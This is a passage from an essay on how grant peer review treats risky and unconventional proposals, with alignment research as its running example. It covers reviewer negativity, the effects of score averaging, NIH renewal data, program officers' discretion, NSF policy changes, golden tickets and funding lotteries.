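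In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. After they saw lower scores, 85% of their comments concerned the proposal's merits, usually a weakness they had now found or decided to take more seriously. After they saw higher scores, 74% did, and more evaluators wrote only that they were confident in their judgement. Reviewers may treat a low score as a sign that somebody else read more carefully.

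These evaluators saw only numbers from strangers and had no discussion. In *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, Oxley (2025) observed the meetings of 75 panels at five funders over three years and interviewed 82 panellists. The panellists tended to dwell on a proposal's faults more than its potential, and discussion usually made this worse. Some funders encouraged fault-finding by telling reviewers that a top-scoring proposal was one without faults. When few proposals could win, panellists came to see their job as finding reasons to reject. If Oxley is right about that, the fall in NIH's success rate to 13% will have made its panels more negative, even if their members haven't changed.

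Other sources disagree about the effect of discussion. *Mitigating Negativity in Science Funding* (2025) also reports that individual reviewers give too much weight to negative information, but finds that group deliberation reduces this tendency. In *Meetings that matter* (2025), Oxley argues that panellists read proposals more systematically when they expect to defend their views in front of colleagues. Both accounts of discussion are plausible, because a careful reader might drop a hasty objection or find new ones. In the filmed NIH-style meetings, a chair's remark led three reviewers to give a worse score, but there were only four panels.

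Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2018), in *Linguistic analysis reveals the hidden details of research grant proposal peer review reports*, showed that the frequency of positive and negative words in written reviews correlates with applicants' final scores. They regard panels as too conservative to fund potentially groundbreaking work, but the correlation doesn't settle that question, because it would appear in any panel whose members wrote what they thought.

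Reviewers are more cautious with some proposals than others. In interviews reported in *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, which covers the medical humanities and social sciences, one reviewer forgave a poorly specified management plan, partly because the reviewer knew the applicant and thought the team was good. Another found a project "terrifically exciting" but marked it down, fearing that the researcher would be overwhelmed by data. If reviewers mostly give the benefit of the doubt to people they know, newcomers will be marked down more for the same faults.

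### How reviewers weigh a risk

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested reactions to risk more directly. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score two invented summaries, like those a panel hears from the member who has read a proposal closely. One described a proposal with no weaknesses, and the other described a proposal that was just as important and innovative but had an inexperienced lead investigator, a risky plan, or both. In the risky plan, the later experiments could not go ahead if the first revealed serious side effects. *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, a shorter account of the same experiment, adds that the plan lacked pilot studies.

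Compared with the flawless proposal, 65% of reviewers gave a worse score to the one with an inexperienced investigator, 79% to the one with a risky plan, and 88% to the one with both. In Gallo and Schmaling's statistical model, the odds of a worse score rose 15-fold, 22-fold and 36-fold respectively, but these estimates are very imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 3-fold to 66-fold.

Any sensible funder would prefer the safer of two equally promising projects, so that preference is not a bias. A more worrying result is that the reviewers' marks for innovation influenced their overall scores less when a proposal contained a risk. If they had been trading risk against promise, innovation should have mattered at least as much for the risky proposals. Gallo and Schmaling suspect that the wording of the summaries played a part. The summaries described the danger concretely but the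 benefit only as "high potential for translational impact". Real applicants face the same problem, because it is much easier to explain how an experiment might fail than what a breakthrough might lead to.

In Gallo and Schmaling's study, reviewers who scored higher on a personality test of openness to experience did not rate the risky proposals more favourably, so a funder that wants bold reviewers probably can't find them with a questionnaire. However, fewer than one in twelve of the reviewers contacted took part, and none read a full proposal.

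### What averaging does to divided opinion

A panel can disadvantage unusual proposals even if none of its members is biased. Suppose four reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, with 9 the best (NIH's scale runs the other way). The first gets 7, 7, 7 and 7, and the second gets 9, 9, 5 and 4. The averages are 7 and 6.75, so a funder that ranks by average score prefers the first, even though half the reviewers gave the second the top score.

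Averaging reviewers' scores penalises disagreement when the funding line is high, because reviewers who favour a proposal can't go above the top score to offset a low one. The average alone doesn't penalise it, since scores of 9, 9, 5 and 5 tie with four 7s. If three reviewers give a proposal the top score of 9 and a fourth gives it a 4, its average is 7.75. That is enough if the line is 7, but if the line is 8, the one sceptic has blocked the proposal and the other three could not have scored it any higher.

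The same thing happens in larger panels, where a quarter of the members can block a proposal but can't get one funded. If a panel of twenty funds proposals that average at least 8, five members who score a proposal 4 will sink it even if the other fifteen give it a 9. But if five members give a proposal a 9 and the other fifteen give it a 7, it averages only 7.5 and isn't funded. In an alignment program, five control researchers could defeat a proposal to define agency because they saw no experiment in it, even if everyone else on the panel supported it.

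In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader tested whether scientists would aggregate scores in this way. They showed 313 biomedical researchers, all of whom had won NIH grants, four projects at a time, each with a title and thirty invented scores, and asked them to rank the projects in the order they would fund them. The average score mattered most, but between projects with the same average, the researchers preferred the one whose reviewers disagreed more. They would give up about 0.1 points of average score for each extra point of variance. The scores 9, 9, 5 and 4 have a variance of about 5.2, which would be worth about half a point, so that proposal would beat the one with four 7s by about 7.3 to 7.

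When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to several sets of review scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed on average. The figure was 10% when they used the preferences of researchers who worked close to the subject. These specialists liked disagreement among reviewers more than the others did, although specialists in Boudreau's experiment also scored proposals more harshly. A separate group of 250 researchers chose a portfolio of four projects and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project that had divided its reviewers, but showed no special preference for such projects when they could add one instead. A program whose budget rises and falls might therefore gradually lose its most disputed work.

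The researchers in the first group also gave good and bad scores similar weight. Changing a 5 to a 1 hurt a project about as much as changing a 5 to a 9 helped it. Carson and colleagues cite Jerrim and de Vries (2020), who found that a single negative review cut an otherwise highly rated proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to 25%. That drop may have little to do with reviewers' psychology, since one low score can pull a proposal's average below a high funding line.

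These findings concern what scientists prefer in a hypothetical choice, with no money of their own at stake, and don't show that disputed projects turn out better. A bonus for proposals that reviewers disagree about might also fail to help the novel ones it is meant for. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed no more about very novel proposals than about conventional ones. The risky proposals in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment did get more widely scattered scores, but they had an added weakness and no added promise.

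### Proposals that nobody writes

Applicants who expect a panel to be cautious will send it cautious proposals. A funder might then score every proposal fairly and still end up with a cautious set of projects, and it would not be able to tell why from its records.

The main evidence is a survey by Fast Grants, a charitable program that made quick awards for Covid research. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78% of its grantees would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Some would be more ambitious, some would switch topics, and some would test ideas their colleagues think unlikely to work. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it is easy to say in a survey that you would be bolder with unrestricted money, and some of the changes might be bad.

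Scientists can also get around a cautious funder by proposing a safe project and paying for a bold one from another source. This is easier for a large laboratory with several grants than for a scientist with only one. Rejection affects research more directly. According to figures from Chubin and Hackett cited in the 2012 working paper, between a third and a half of natural scientists stop working on a line of research after their proposal for it is turned down.

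### Renewals at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for a penalty on risk in NIH's decisions. They had no access to rejected proposals, so they studied what happened when a grant ended and the researcher could apply to renew it. Their data cover 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, of which about 45% led to a renewal. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers that each grant had produced, and compared the riskiest and safest tenths of grants with those in between. They controlled for the researcher's age, past citations, funding and many other factors.

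| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Safest tenth, compared with the middle | Riskiest tenth, compared with the middle | Total gap in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the earlier papers it built on | +8.9 points | −2.2 points | 11.1 points |
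| Pivoting | The researcher moves away from their own earlier topics | +4.1 points | −2.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | The topics differ from those of others funded through the same panel | +2.7 points | −1.3 points | 4.0 points |

The gaps amount to declines of 20.5%, 24.4%, 15.2% and 9.5% relative to typical renewal rates. They persisted across NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over the decades. In every row, though, more of the gap comes from safe grants doing better than the middle than from risky grants doing worse. This is clearest for disruption, where the most disruptive grants did only slightly worse than the middle, while grants that consolidated existing knowledge did much better. NIH seems to have rewarded safe work more than it punished risky work, although under a fixed budget, rewarding safe work also leaves less money for risky work.

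Novel grants, meaning those that used newer combinations of medical terms, were renewed more often, by about as much as risky grants were renewed less often. This result may differ from that of Boudreau's experiment because the two studies measured different things. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a combination as new if it had first appeared within the past three years, so a researcher could score well by joining a fashionable topic early. Boudreau and colleagues counted only combinations that had never appeared at all. Their evaluators also judged untested ideas, whereas a renewal panel sees novel work that has already produced papers. Panels may well like novelty that is moderate or has begun to produce results, but be wary of extreme and untested ideas, such as those in much theoretical alignment research.

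The renewal data don't prove that risk caused the lower rates. Some grants ended because the researcher never applied to renew them, and someone who has changed direction has less reason to continue an old project. Azoulay and Greenblatt partly tested this explanation and found a similar penalty among researchers who depended heavily on NIH. They also found a penalty where a panel had approved an original proposal that announced the change of direction. But every grant in the sample had already won funding once, so the true penalty would be larger if NIH had rejected the riskiest proposals at that stage or researchers had never submitted them.

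The result for pivoting should concern public funders of alignment research, because they are asking researchers to pivot. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, wants cognitive scientists and information theorists to take up problems they have never worked on. At NIH, the penalty for most kinds of risk also seems to have been larger for researchers on their first grant and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although the estimates for Academy members are imprecise. Alignment is a young field, with many researchers on their first grant and few Academy members.

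### When marking down risk is right

A panel that marks down risky proposals may be judging them correctly. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 1, and another has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 5. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.5, so the panel should choose the first. If the second project's result were worth 20, its expected value would be 2, and the panel should choose it instead. The right choice here depends on how much a success would be worth, and Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agree poorly about a project's significance.

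Investors usually expect a higher return for taking more risk, but no market enforces this in science. The Human Genome Project was both very important and very likely to succeed, and many projects are neither important nor likely to succeed. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that riskier research is more important on average, but admit that the evidence is limited. They add that scientists may be overconfident about their own ideas, which gives others good reason to be sceptical.

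A funder can take more risk than a scientist can. A researcher with one project that has a 10% chance of success will probably fail. A funder with twenty such projects has an 88% chance of at least one success if they succeed or fail independently. Twenty alignment projects that all rely on the same doubtful assumption about future AI systems would not be independent, so the funder would also need to spread its money across schools of thought.

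Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think NIH's penalty was too large. First, a funder should be most willing to take risks where it knows least, but the penalties for pivoting and standing out were larger in novel areas of research, while the other two measures showed no clear difference. Second, they apply the economist Gary Becker's test for discrimination. If a bank demands more from one group of borrowers, those it accepts from that group should repay better than its other customers. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from risky projects more often than papers from other projects, which suggests that risky projects had to meet a higher standard to be renewed.

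The second argument is suggestive at best. One of the four measures gave the opposite result after controlling for the grant's earlier productivity, and patents are a poor measure of basic research. The comparison also averages over all renewed grants, when it should look at those that were only just renewed. If risky projects vary more in promise, the ones that meet a given standard will be better on average, even when every project is held to the same standard.

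Like the citation studies, this evidence does not cover what the rejected projects would have achieved. To find out whether its panel was too cautious, a funder would have to fund some of the proposals the panel scored low and follow them for years.

### Tolerating early failure

Researchers also respond to what happens after a project fails. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared NIH grantees with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that funds scientists instead of specific projects and tolerates early failure. They found that the Howard Hughes program encouraged more risk-taking.

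Azoulay and Greenblatt caution that this doesn't prove NIH's panels punish risk. Howard Hughes investigators are an elite group with more freedom and security than most grantees, so it is hard to separate the effect of forgiving failure from these other differences. But the comparison suggests that a funder can get bolder research by changing the terms of its grants as well as how it scores proposals. A three-year grant whose renewal depends on results will discourage risky work even if the panel that awarded it favoured risk.

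Forgiving failure is difficult because a bold project that didn't work and a bad idea can look the same afterwards if neither produced papers. Medical funders can at least ask whether the experiment was a fair test of the hypothesis, but funders of theoretical alignment research often lack even that check.

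## Program officers and golden tickets

A panel that ranks proposals by average score will reject some that one or two members think are outstanding. A funder can fund a few of these by letting one person overrule the average. Program officers at many American agencies already have some of this power. A golden ticket gives it to a reviewer, usually for one proposal per round. Either arrangement helps only if that person knows something about a proposal that the average score doesn't reflect.

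### What program officers can do

An NSF program officer influences the result before anyone scores a proposal, by choosing the reviewers. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, but the officer decides whether to follow these suggestions, according to *Chapter III* of an older edition of NSF's guide for applicants. In alignment, the choice of reviewers could matter more than any later choice. A proposal to define agency will probably get different scores from three agent foundations researchers than from three control researchers, so the officer can affect the result without overruling any reviewer.

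Once the reviews are in, the officer can recommend awards out of score order. Suppose a program has money for ten proposals, and five of the top ten test defences against backdoors. The officer might fund three of those five and replace the other two with the proposals ranked eleventh and fourteenth, which study something else. Panels find this hard to do because they score proposals one at a time, and the value of a fifth backdoor study depends on whether the program is also funding the other four.

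NSF officers can also make small grants without outside review. EAGER grants fund risky exploratory work, with up to $300,000 over two years, and RAPID grants fund urgent work, with up to $200,000 over one year. NSF's acting head announced in September 2026 that the agency plans to offer more short grants of this kind, with applications of a few pages and quick decisions (Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). A wrong decision on a small grant wastes little money, while a good one may give a researcher the first results that a panel would want to see. This is useful if panels like novel work mainly after it has begun to produce papers.

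At NIH, the institutes' leaders have most of the discretion. When institutes still published paylines, they could fund a proposal that missed the line, but Lindner and Nakamura's data suggest that they rarely went far beyond it. The 2009 stimulus grants did about as well per dollar as grants that had met the line, but this is weak evidence for discretion because the extra money mostly let the institute fund proposals further down its list.

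Under NIH's proposal to hide final scores from its own program staff, the "competitive" category would run from the 26th to the 50th percentile, so an officer could not tell a near miss from a proposal in the middle of the field. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, predicts that officers would rank proposals unofficially from the written critiques and keep no record of the rankings. NIH is right that small differences in score mean little, but an officer who passes over a proposal with a score of 20 for one with a worse score of 31 has to explain why, and nobody can ask for that explanation if the officer never saw the scores.

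### Program directors at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy technology, gives its staff far more freedom. Outside experts review the proposals, but program directors choose which to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), whose study Wang summarises, found that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about and proposals that reviewers described as creative. In an earlier version of the paper, the preference for disputed proposals was strongest when at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea.

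These directors would therefore often fund proposals that are at a disadvantage when ranked by average score under a high funding line, such as one with scores of 9, 9, 5 and 4. Their choices resemble those of the biomedical researchers in Carson's experiment, who preferred disputed projects when average scores were equal. But the ARPA-E directors were spending real money, and Goldstein and Kearney could examine the results. They found that the directors' preferences did not significantly reduce short-term project performance.

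This is the most encouraging evidence for expert discretion, but it is limited. Disputed projects could have performed modestly worse without the difference being statistically significant. The main reason to fund a disputed project is that it might produce large benefits in the long run, which short-term performance can't measure. Program directors at ARPA-E also manage projects after choosing them, so a disputed project may have done well partly because a director who believed in it gave it more attention. Wang adds that the study did not compare the directors' choices with another way of spending the same money, such as funding the proposals with the best average scores.

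Program directors can also measure progress more easily in energy technology than in much of alignment research. They can test whether a battery stores the promised amount of energy. A director of an AI control program could set similar targets for how much sabotage a monitoring system catches, but a director funding new definitions of agency would have to rely on judgement throughout.

### When discretion does worse than scores

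In *Administrative discretion in scientific funding* (2020), Ginther and Heggeness reached a less favourable conclusion about NIH staff. They studied a prestigious NIH program for training young researchers, in which staff and institute leaders could depart from the order of the review scores. Peer review was better than staff discretion at predicting who would go on to an independent research career. Choosing a promising person is a different task from choosing a promising project, and staff may have had other aims, such as supporting a neglected field. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who overrules the scores knows better than the reviewers.

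People who are free to depart from the average score don't always side with a lone enthusiastic reviewer. Wang cites a study by Sorrell and colleagues (2018) of 280 applications with 1,561 outside reviews. The average score predicted the funding board's decision better than any single reviewer's score did, with an area under the curve of 0.75 compared with 0.62. A program officer also has a reason for caution that a reviewer lacks. If the officer overrules a panel to fund a project and it fails, everyone will know whose decision it was.

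A program officer's mistakes also tend to run in the same direction. Different panels may make different mistakes, and some will cancel out across a program. If one officer underrates agent foundations, every proposal in that area will be at a disadvantage for as long as the officer stays in the job. A funder could reduce this risk by dividing its budget among several officers with different views, or by replacing officers every few years.

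In July 2026 the president's science adviser and budget director sent agencies a memo on research priorities, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). It recommends recruiting leading scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs for limited periods and giving them "genuine discretion" to define problems and build a portfolio. It also calls for strict enforcement of agencies' conflict-of-interest policies. Strict enforcement would be especially hard in alignment, because anyone who knows a small field well enough to run a program in it will probably have worked with many of the applicants.

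### Fewer reviews at NSF

NSF's program officers gained discretion in December 2025, when the agency lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two. They no longer have to explain in writing why they used fewer than three, and in some cases only one review has to come from outside the agency, according to McKenzie (2026) in *FYI science policy briefs*. According to the NSF staff memo that announced the change, program officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without the usual three reviews. NSF also made the change because it was short of staff. By February 2026 it had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier, according to Cobb (2026) in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*.

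If NSF's reviewers agree about as much as the NIH reviewers that Erosheva and colleagues studied, using two reviews instead of three lowers their combined reliability from 0.61 to 0.51. This assumes that both reviews are independent of the officer's opinion, but the officer who recommends the award may also write the internal review. NSF allows this only rarely, and the officer must have the right expertise and no conflict of interest.

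Panel meetings also became optional under rules that took effect on December 15, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* from COSSA, an association of social science organisations. An officer may now recommend an award without a panel discussion if the individual reviews support it. Some proposals recommended this way would have fared differently in a meeting. Carpenter and colleagues (2015), whom Wang cites, found that discussion moved roughly one application in ten across a notional funding line, more often downward than upward. It is unknown whether the panels were right to change their minds.

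The memo also strongly encourages officers to reject low-scoring proposals without discussion. Panel members used to be able to ask for a discussion of such a proposal, but NSF has removed that right. It gave unusual work modest protection, since a member who loved a proposal could try to persuade the others. Now the member has to persuade the program officer through a written review. Nine months after removing the right, NSF announced that it would experiment with golden tickets, which would give reviewers a much stronger version of it.

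The same memo calls for panel summaries of three to five sentences that record the main reasons for a recommendation and any significant disagreement. Such short summaries save time but leave less evidence of why an officer followed one reviewer and ignored another.

### From experts to political appointees

The arguments for program officers assume that the person with discretion is an expert. In the United States, President Trump moved some of that discretion to political appointees with Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, signed on August 7, 2025. The order requires each agency head to name a senior appointee, who must set up a review to check that new calls for proposals and discretionary grants are consistent with the agency's priorities and the national interest. Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice. Appointees must use their own judgement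 and may not "routinely defer" to the recommendations of others. Where applicable, awards must also advance the president's policy priorities.

At NSF, a division director has to agree to a program officer's recommendation, and the agency's Chief Science Officer then gives final sign-off. According to the NSF memo of December 2025, this sign-off is meant to keep awards in line with the executive order. NSF's program officers have therefore gained power over reviewers, but their own recommendations face a new check from above.

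The order also required the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise government-wide grant rules. OMB published its proposal in May 2026. According to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026), it would give political appointees the power to approve awards, let agencies end active grants at any time based on their priorities, and limit funding for publication fees and international collaboration. Vergano warned in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research* (2026) that the proposal would make the review of research grants opaque. It drew almost half a million comments and threats of lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

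NSF drafted a new version of its grant guide that would have adopted much of OMB's proposal before OMB finalized it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research at Risk* objected that the draft would let NSF end existing grants if they conflicted with an administration's political priorities. In November 2026 NSF dropped the plan, at least for now. Congress was also blocking the government-wide rules, and Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026) says Congress could extend the block in its next spending bill. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) calls for a permanent block.

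Political review can spread without a new rule. In October, already approved NASA grants were facing extra reviews and delays. *NASA Funding Delays Raise Alarms for Researchers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that observers feared the agency was quietly introducing the proposed political checks. A month earlier, *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (McKenzie, 2026) had reported that NSF and the Department of Commerce had deleted warnings about political interference from their official policies, although NSF's earlier policy had prohibited such interference.

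Some political control is defensible because research agencies spend public money, and an elected government is entitled to decide how much of it goes to cancer, fusion or AI safety. The case for political control over individual awards is much weaker. An appointee who has never worked on alignment can't help judge whether a particular proposal is good, and so can improve the choice only by noticing a conflict with public priorities that everyone else missed. The government could state those priorities in the call for proposals, so that applicants see them before spending weeks on an application.

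An AI safety research program is particularly exposed to this kind of interference, because its grantees may find serious faults in the products of companies that a government wants to promote. The power to end grants at any time would make the problem worse by depriving researchers of the security that seems to make Howard Hughes investigators bolder.

### From the Villum Experiment to NSF

The longest-running golden ticket belongs to Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation that supports scientific research. Since 2017, each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program has had a "decisive vote" that guarantees funding for one proposal per round. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, so they can't easily use the vote to help a friend. The published study of the program, by Bloch and colleagues (2026), used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees thought about risk. As Wang points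 out, it did not test whether the proposals that won a decisive vote led to better research than other proposals would have.

NSF's technology directorate described a similar scheme in 2023 and is piloting golden tickets, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) also proposes a new office for metascience, the study of how science works, which would try golden tickets along with quick grants and longer ones. In July 2026, a White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, recommended wider use of golden tickets. The White House memo of the same month gave agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion 90 days to explain how they would carry out its advice on funding methods, including golden tickets.

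These plans give reviewers different powers under the same name. A Villum reviewer can guarantee a grant. Kratsios and Vought write of letting an agency's technical reviewers "recommend" unconventional proposals that might not survive a panel. Stone promises to let reviewers "champion" such proposals but adds that everything NSF funds must still meet a standard of rigor. If NSF's tickets only get a proposal past the panel, the proposal will still need the support of the program officer, the division director and the Chief Science Officer. Any of them could stop it, which would be easy to do if most of the panel disliked it.

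A funder also has to limit the number of tickets. If a panel of ten has money for twenty awards and each member holds a ticket, the members could individually choose half of the awards. Each ticket also displaces a proposal that would otherwise have been funded, and that loss matters more as budgets shrink. The budget request that proposed the trials also proposed a 54% cut to NSF. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that NSF would make 2,100 research grants in fiscal 2027, down from 5,800 in 2025. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before.

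Some researchers doubt that the new office will produce trustworthy evidence. In *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026), Mary Feeney, a former NSF program director, says that many people at the agency probably want such an office, but that it would have to be independent and free of a political agenda. *New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty, 2026) argues that there is a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody can properly judge most proposed reforms of NSF because funders have experimented so little and agree so little on how to measure research quality.

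### What a lone high score can tell a funder

Reviewers with a golden ticket would often find a rejected proposal to use it on. In four sections of a call by the Swiss National Science Foundation, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals, or 22%, had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. But a lone high score may reflect insight or error, and the simple model of reviewing helps to separate the two.

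Write q for a proposal's quality and eᵢ for reviewer i's error. Subtracting the panel's average from that reviewer's score gives

(q + eᵢ) − (q + ē) = eᵢ − ē

where ē is the average error. Quality cancels out, so the gap between an enthusiast and the rest of the panel depends only on their errors. If the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are equally large for every reviewer, the gap contains no information about quality beyond what the average already provides. A proposal with scores of 9, 5, 5 and 5 and one with four 6s have the same average, and a funder should expect them to be equally good.

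The answer changes if the enthusiast knows more than the others. Suppose the reviewer who gave the 9 is a specialist whose errors have a quarter of the variance of everyone else's. The best estimate weights each score by the inverse of its error variance, so the specialist's score counts four times:

(4 × 9 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 7 ≈ 7.3

The disputed proposal is now clearly better than the one with four 6s. By the same reasoning, a specialist's low score should also count for more. If the specialist gives a 3 and the others each give a 7, the average is again 6, but the weighted estimate is 4.7. Golden tickets therefore use only part of what a specialist knows, because they let an informed reviewer rescue a proposal but not block one.

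A funder can't tell from scores alone which reviewer is informed. A golden ticket might reveal this, because a reviewer who has only one will presumably save it for a proposal they understand well and feel sure about. This is the best argument for golden tickets. If it is right, real tickets should work better than a computer program that looks for lone high scores.

### A test on rejected conference papers

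In September 2026, Wang tested the computer version on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Unlike most funders, ICLR publishes its reviews of rejected work. Wang left out 2020 because the scoring scale was different that year.

Wang imagined that each year the conference had accepted 10% more papers than it did, and compared several ways of choosing the extra papers. The simplest was to take the rejected papers with the best average scores. Another took those with the highest single score, and a third took those whose scores had the largest variance. To imitate a golden ticket, Wang ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after removing the part of the gap that the average score and the number of reviewers would predict. The benchmark was a lottery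 among all the rejected papers.

Wang measured a paper's success by its citation percentile, its position among that year's submissions ranked by citations over two years. The table compares each rule with the lottery.

| How the extra papers are chosen | Average gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
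| Largest variance in scores | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Lone support (imitation golden ticket) | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Papers with the best averages ranked 7.75 percentile points above those with a lone enthusiast (interval 4.35 to 11.09). The gap was larger, up to 12.15 points, when Wang counted citations over three years or used a different range of conference years. Going a little further down the existing ranking therefore selected more-cited papers than looking for lone enthusiasts did.

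Choosing papers by their highest single score did nearly as well as choosing by their average, but this does not by itself support golden tickets, because a paper with one very high score usually has a good average too. Once Wang removed the part of the highest score that the average could predict, its advantage over the lottery disappeared. Wang also paired papers from the same year that had the same average and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had any score high enough for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the difference in citations was 0.17 percentile points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. A difference near zero is what the simple model predicts when reviewers are equally well informed.

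Wang concluded that choosing papers by lone support was practically equivalent to a lottery, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than five percentile points. This conclusion is less secure than the comparison with average scores, because it held when the conference accepted 10% more papers but not when it accepted 5% more, and because Wang settled on the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results.

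The benchmark lottery was also unusually easy to beat. Funders that use lotteries normally hold them among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough, whereas Wang's included every rejected paper. Average scores beat this lottery, which shows that reviewers can tell weak papers from nearly acceptable ones, but not that they can rank the nearly acceptable ones.

The result for variance is harder to explain. Choosing papers that divided their reviewers beat lone support by about three points, even though one hostile reviewer can produce high variance as easily as one enthusiast can. Perhaps the low score is sometimes a mistake, and the other reviewers were right to like the paper. Wang treats this result as exploratory because the variance rule did not clearly beat the lottery and its performance varied considerably from year to year. Other studies of divided opinion have also had mixed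 results. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that inconsistent reviews at the same conference were associated with more citations, while Barnett and colleagues (2018) found no such relationship among 227 funded grants.

### Why real tickets might do better

The rule Wang tested is cruder than a reviewer with a golden ticket. It ranks papers by how far one score stands out from the rest, so it can select a paper that nobody liked much but one reviewer disliked less than the others did. It also can't reproduce the scarcity of tickets. A reviewer with a single ticket would have to choose one of all the proposals they had read. ICLR gives reviewers a new anonymous name for every paper, so Wang could not tell whether a high score came from someone who gives them freely or someone who had never given one before. The scores may also date from after the reviewers' discussion, by which time some early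 enthusiasts could have changed their minds.

Citations are a particularly poor way to judge golden tickets. Supporters hope that a few tickets will lead to breakthroughs a panel would have missed, but they don't expect the average ticket to do well. Citation percentiles obscure such breakthroughs because even the most cited paper of the year can't score above 100. If 99 of 100 papers are at the 50th percentile and the last one transforms the field, the average rises only to 50.5. Wang acknowledges that the study does not establish how the rules compare at finding exceptional work.

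Wang could find no citation record for nearly a third of the rejected papers. Average scores still beat lone support under three assumptions about these papers, but the result could change if most of them were papers that a lone supporter was right about. A conference also judges finished papers, whereas a funder judges plans, and one reviewer may be more likely to see something the others miss when the work doesn't exist yet.

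Villum could answer some of these questions because it has years of records of real decisive votes and could track both rejected applicants and grantees. But proposals that win a decisive vote differ from those that don't, so Villum would need a fair comparison group to measure the vote's effect. Until a funder does this, Wang's result leaves the burden of proof on supporters of golden tickets. A funder with money for five more grants has some evidence for giving them to the next five proposals on its list, and no evidence yet that five golden tickets would do better.

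That evidence comes from reviewers who work in one field and broadly agree on what a good machine-learning paper looks like. Where schools disagree about what counts as progress, the largest school will like most of the next five proposals on the list. A ticket could help a smaller school, but only if one of its members is on the panel. In Gillies's example, a school has 5% of the field's researchers, so a panel of ten drawn at random has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Otherwise, the school's proposals would depend on a program officer having thought to invite a member onto the panel.

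## How partial lotteries work

In a partial lottery, reviewers choose which proposals enter a draw, which then determines some or all of the awards. Unlike a golden ticket, this can help an unusual proposal that has no champion on the panel. Greenberg went further in 1998, proposing to abolish review panels and draw lots among all qualified applicants. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, knew of no funder that had tried his proposal.

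### Four forms of lottery

Suppose again that a funder receives 100 proposals and has money for 13. In a tie-break lottery, the panel ranks the proposals as usual and the funder accepts them from the top down. If the panel can't separate the proposals at the funding line, the funder draws lots among them. It might fund 11 proposals outright and draw the last two from a group of five. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) and the Research Council of Norway have used this form.

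In a fundable-pool lottery, the panel only decides which proposals are good enough to fund. If 40 qualify, each enters the draw with a 32.5% chance of being funded. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have used this form.

A funder can also let outstanding proposals skip the draw, which is known as a bypass. If five proposals bypass it, the other 35 in the fundable pool compete for eight awards, each with a 23% chance. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund have run lotteries with a bypass. With this form, one funder might choose 10% of its awards by lot and another 90%.

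In lottery-first selection, the draw comes before full review. The funder might draw 50 names from 100 interested researchers, invite only those 50 to write proposals, and let a panel choose the best 13. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German funding line that used this method. According to CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from a coalition for reforming research assessment, the main advantage is that researchers who lose the draw don't waste time on an application. If a proposal takes 22 working days, the Australian median, the 50 researchers who lose the draw save 1,100 working days in total. The disadvantage is that nobody reads their ideas, however good they are.

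All the lotteries that Feliciani and colleagues found gave every proposal in the draw the same chance. Valdivia (2021), in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, suggests doubling a researcher's chances after each loss, so that a finalist who had lost three times would have eight times the usual chance. Valdivia concedes that the funder might then have to limit the number of repeat finalists, who might otherwise crowd out newcomers.

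### The Swiss rule

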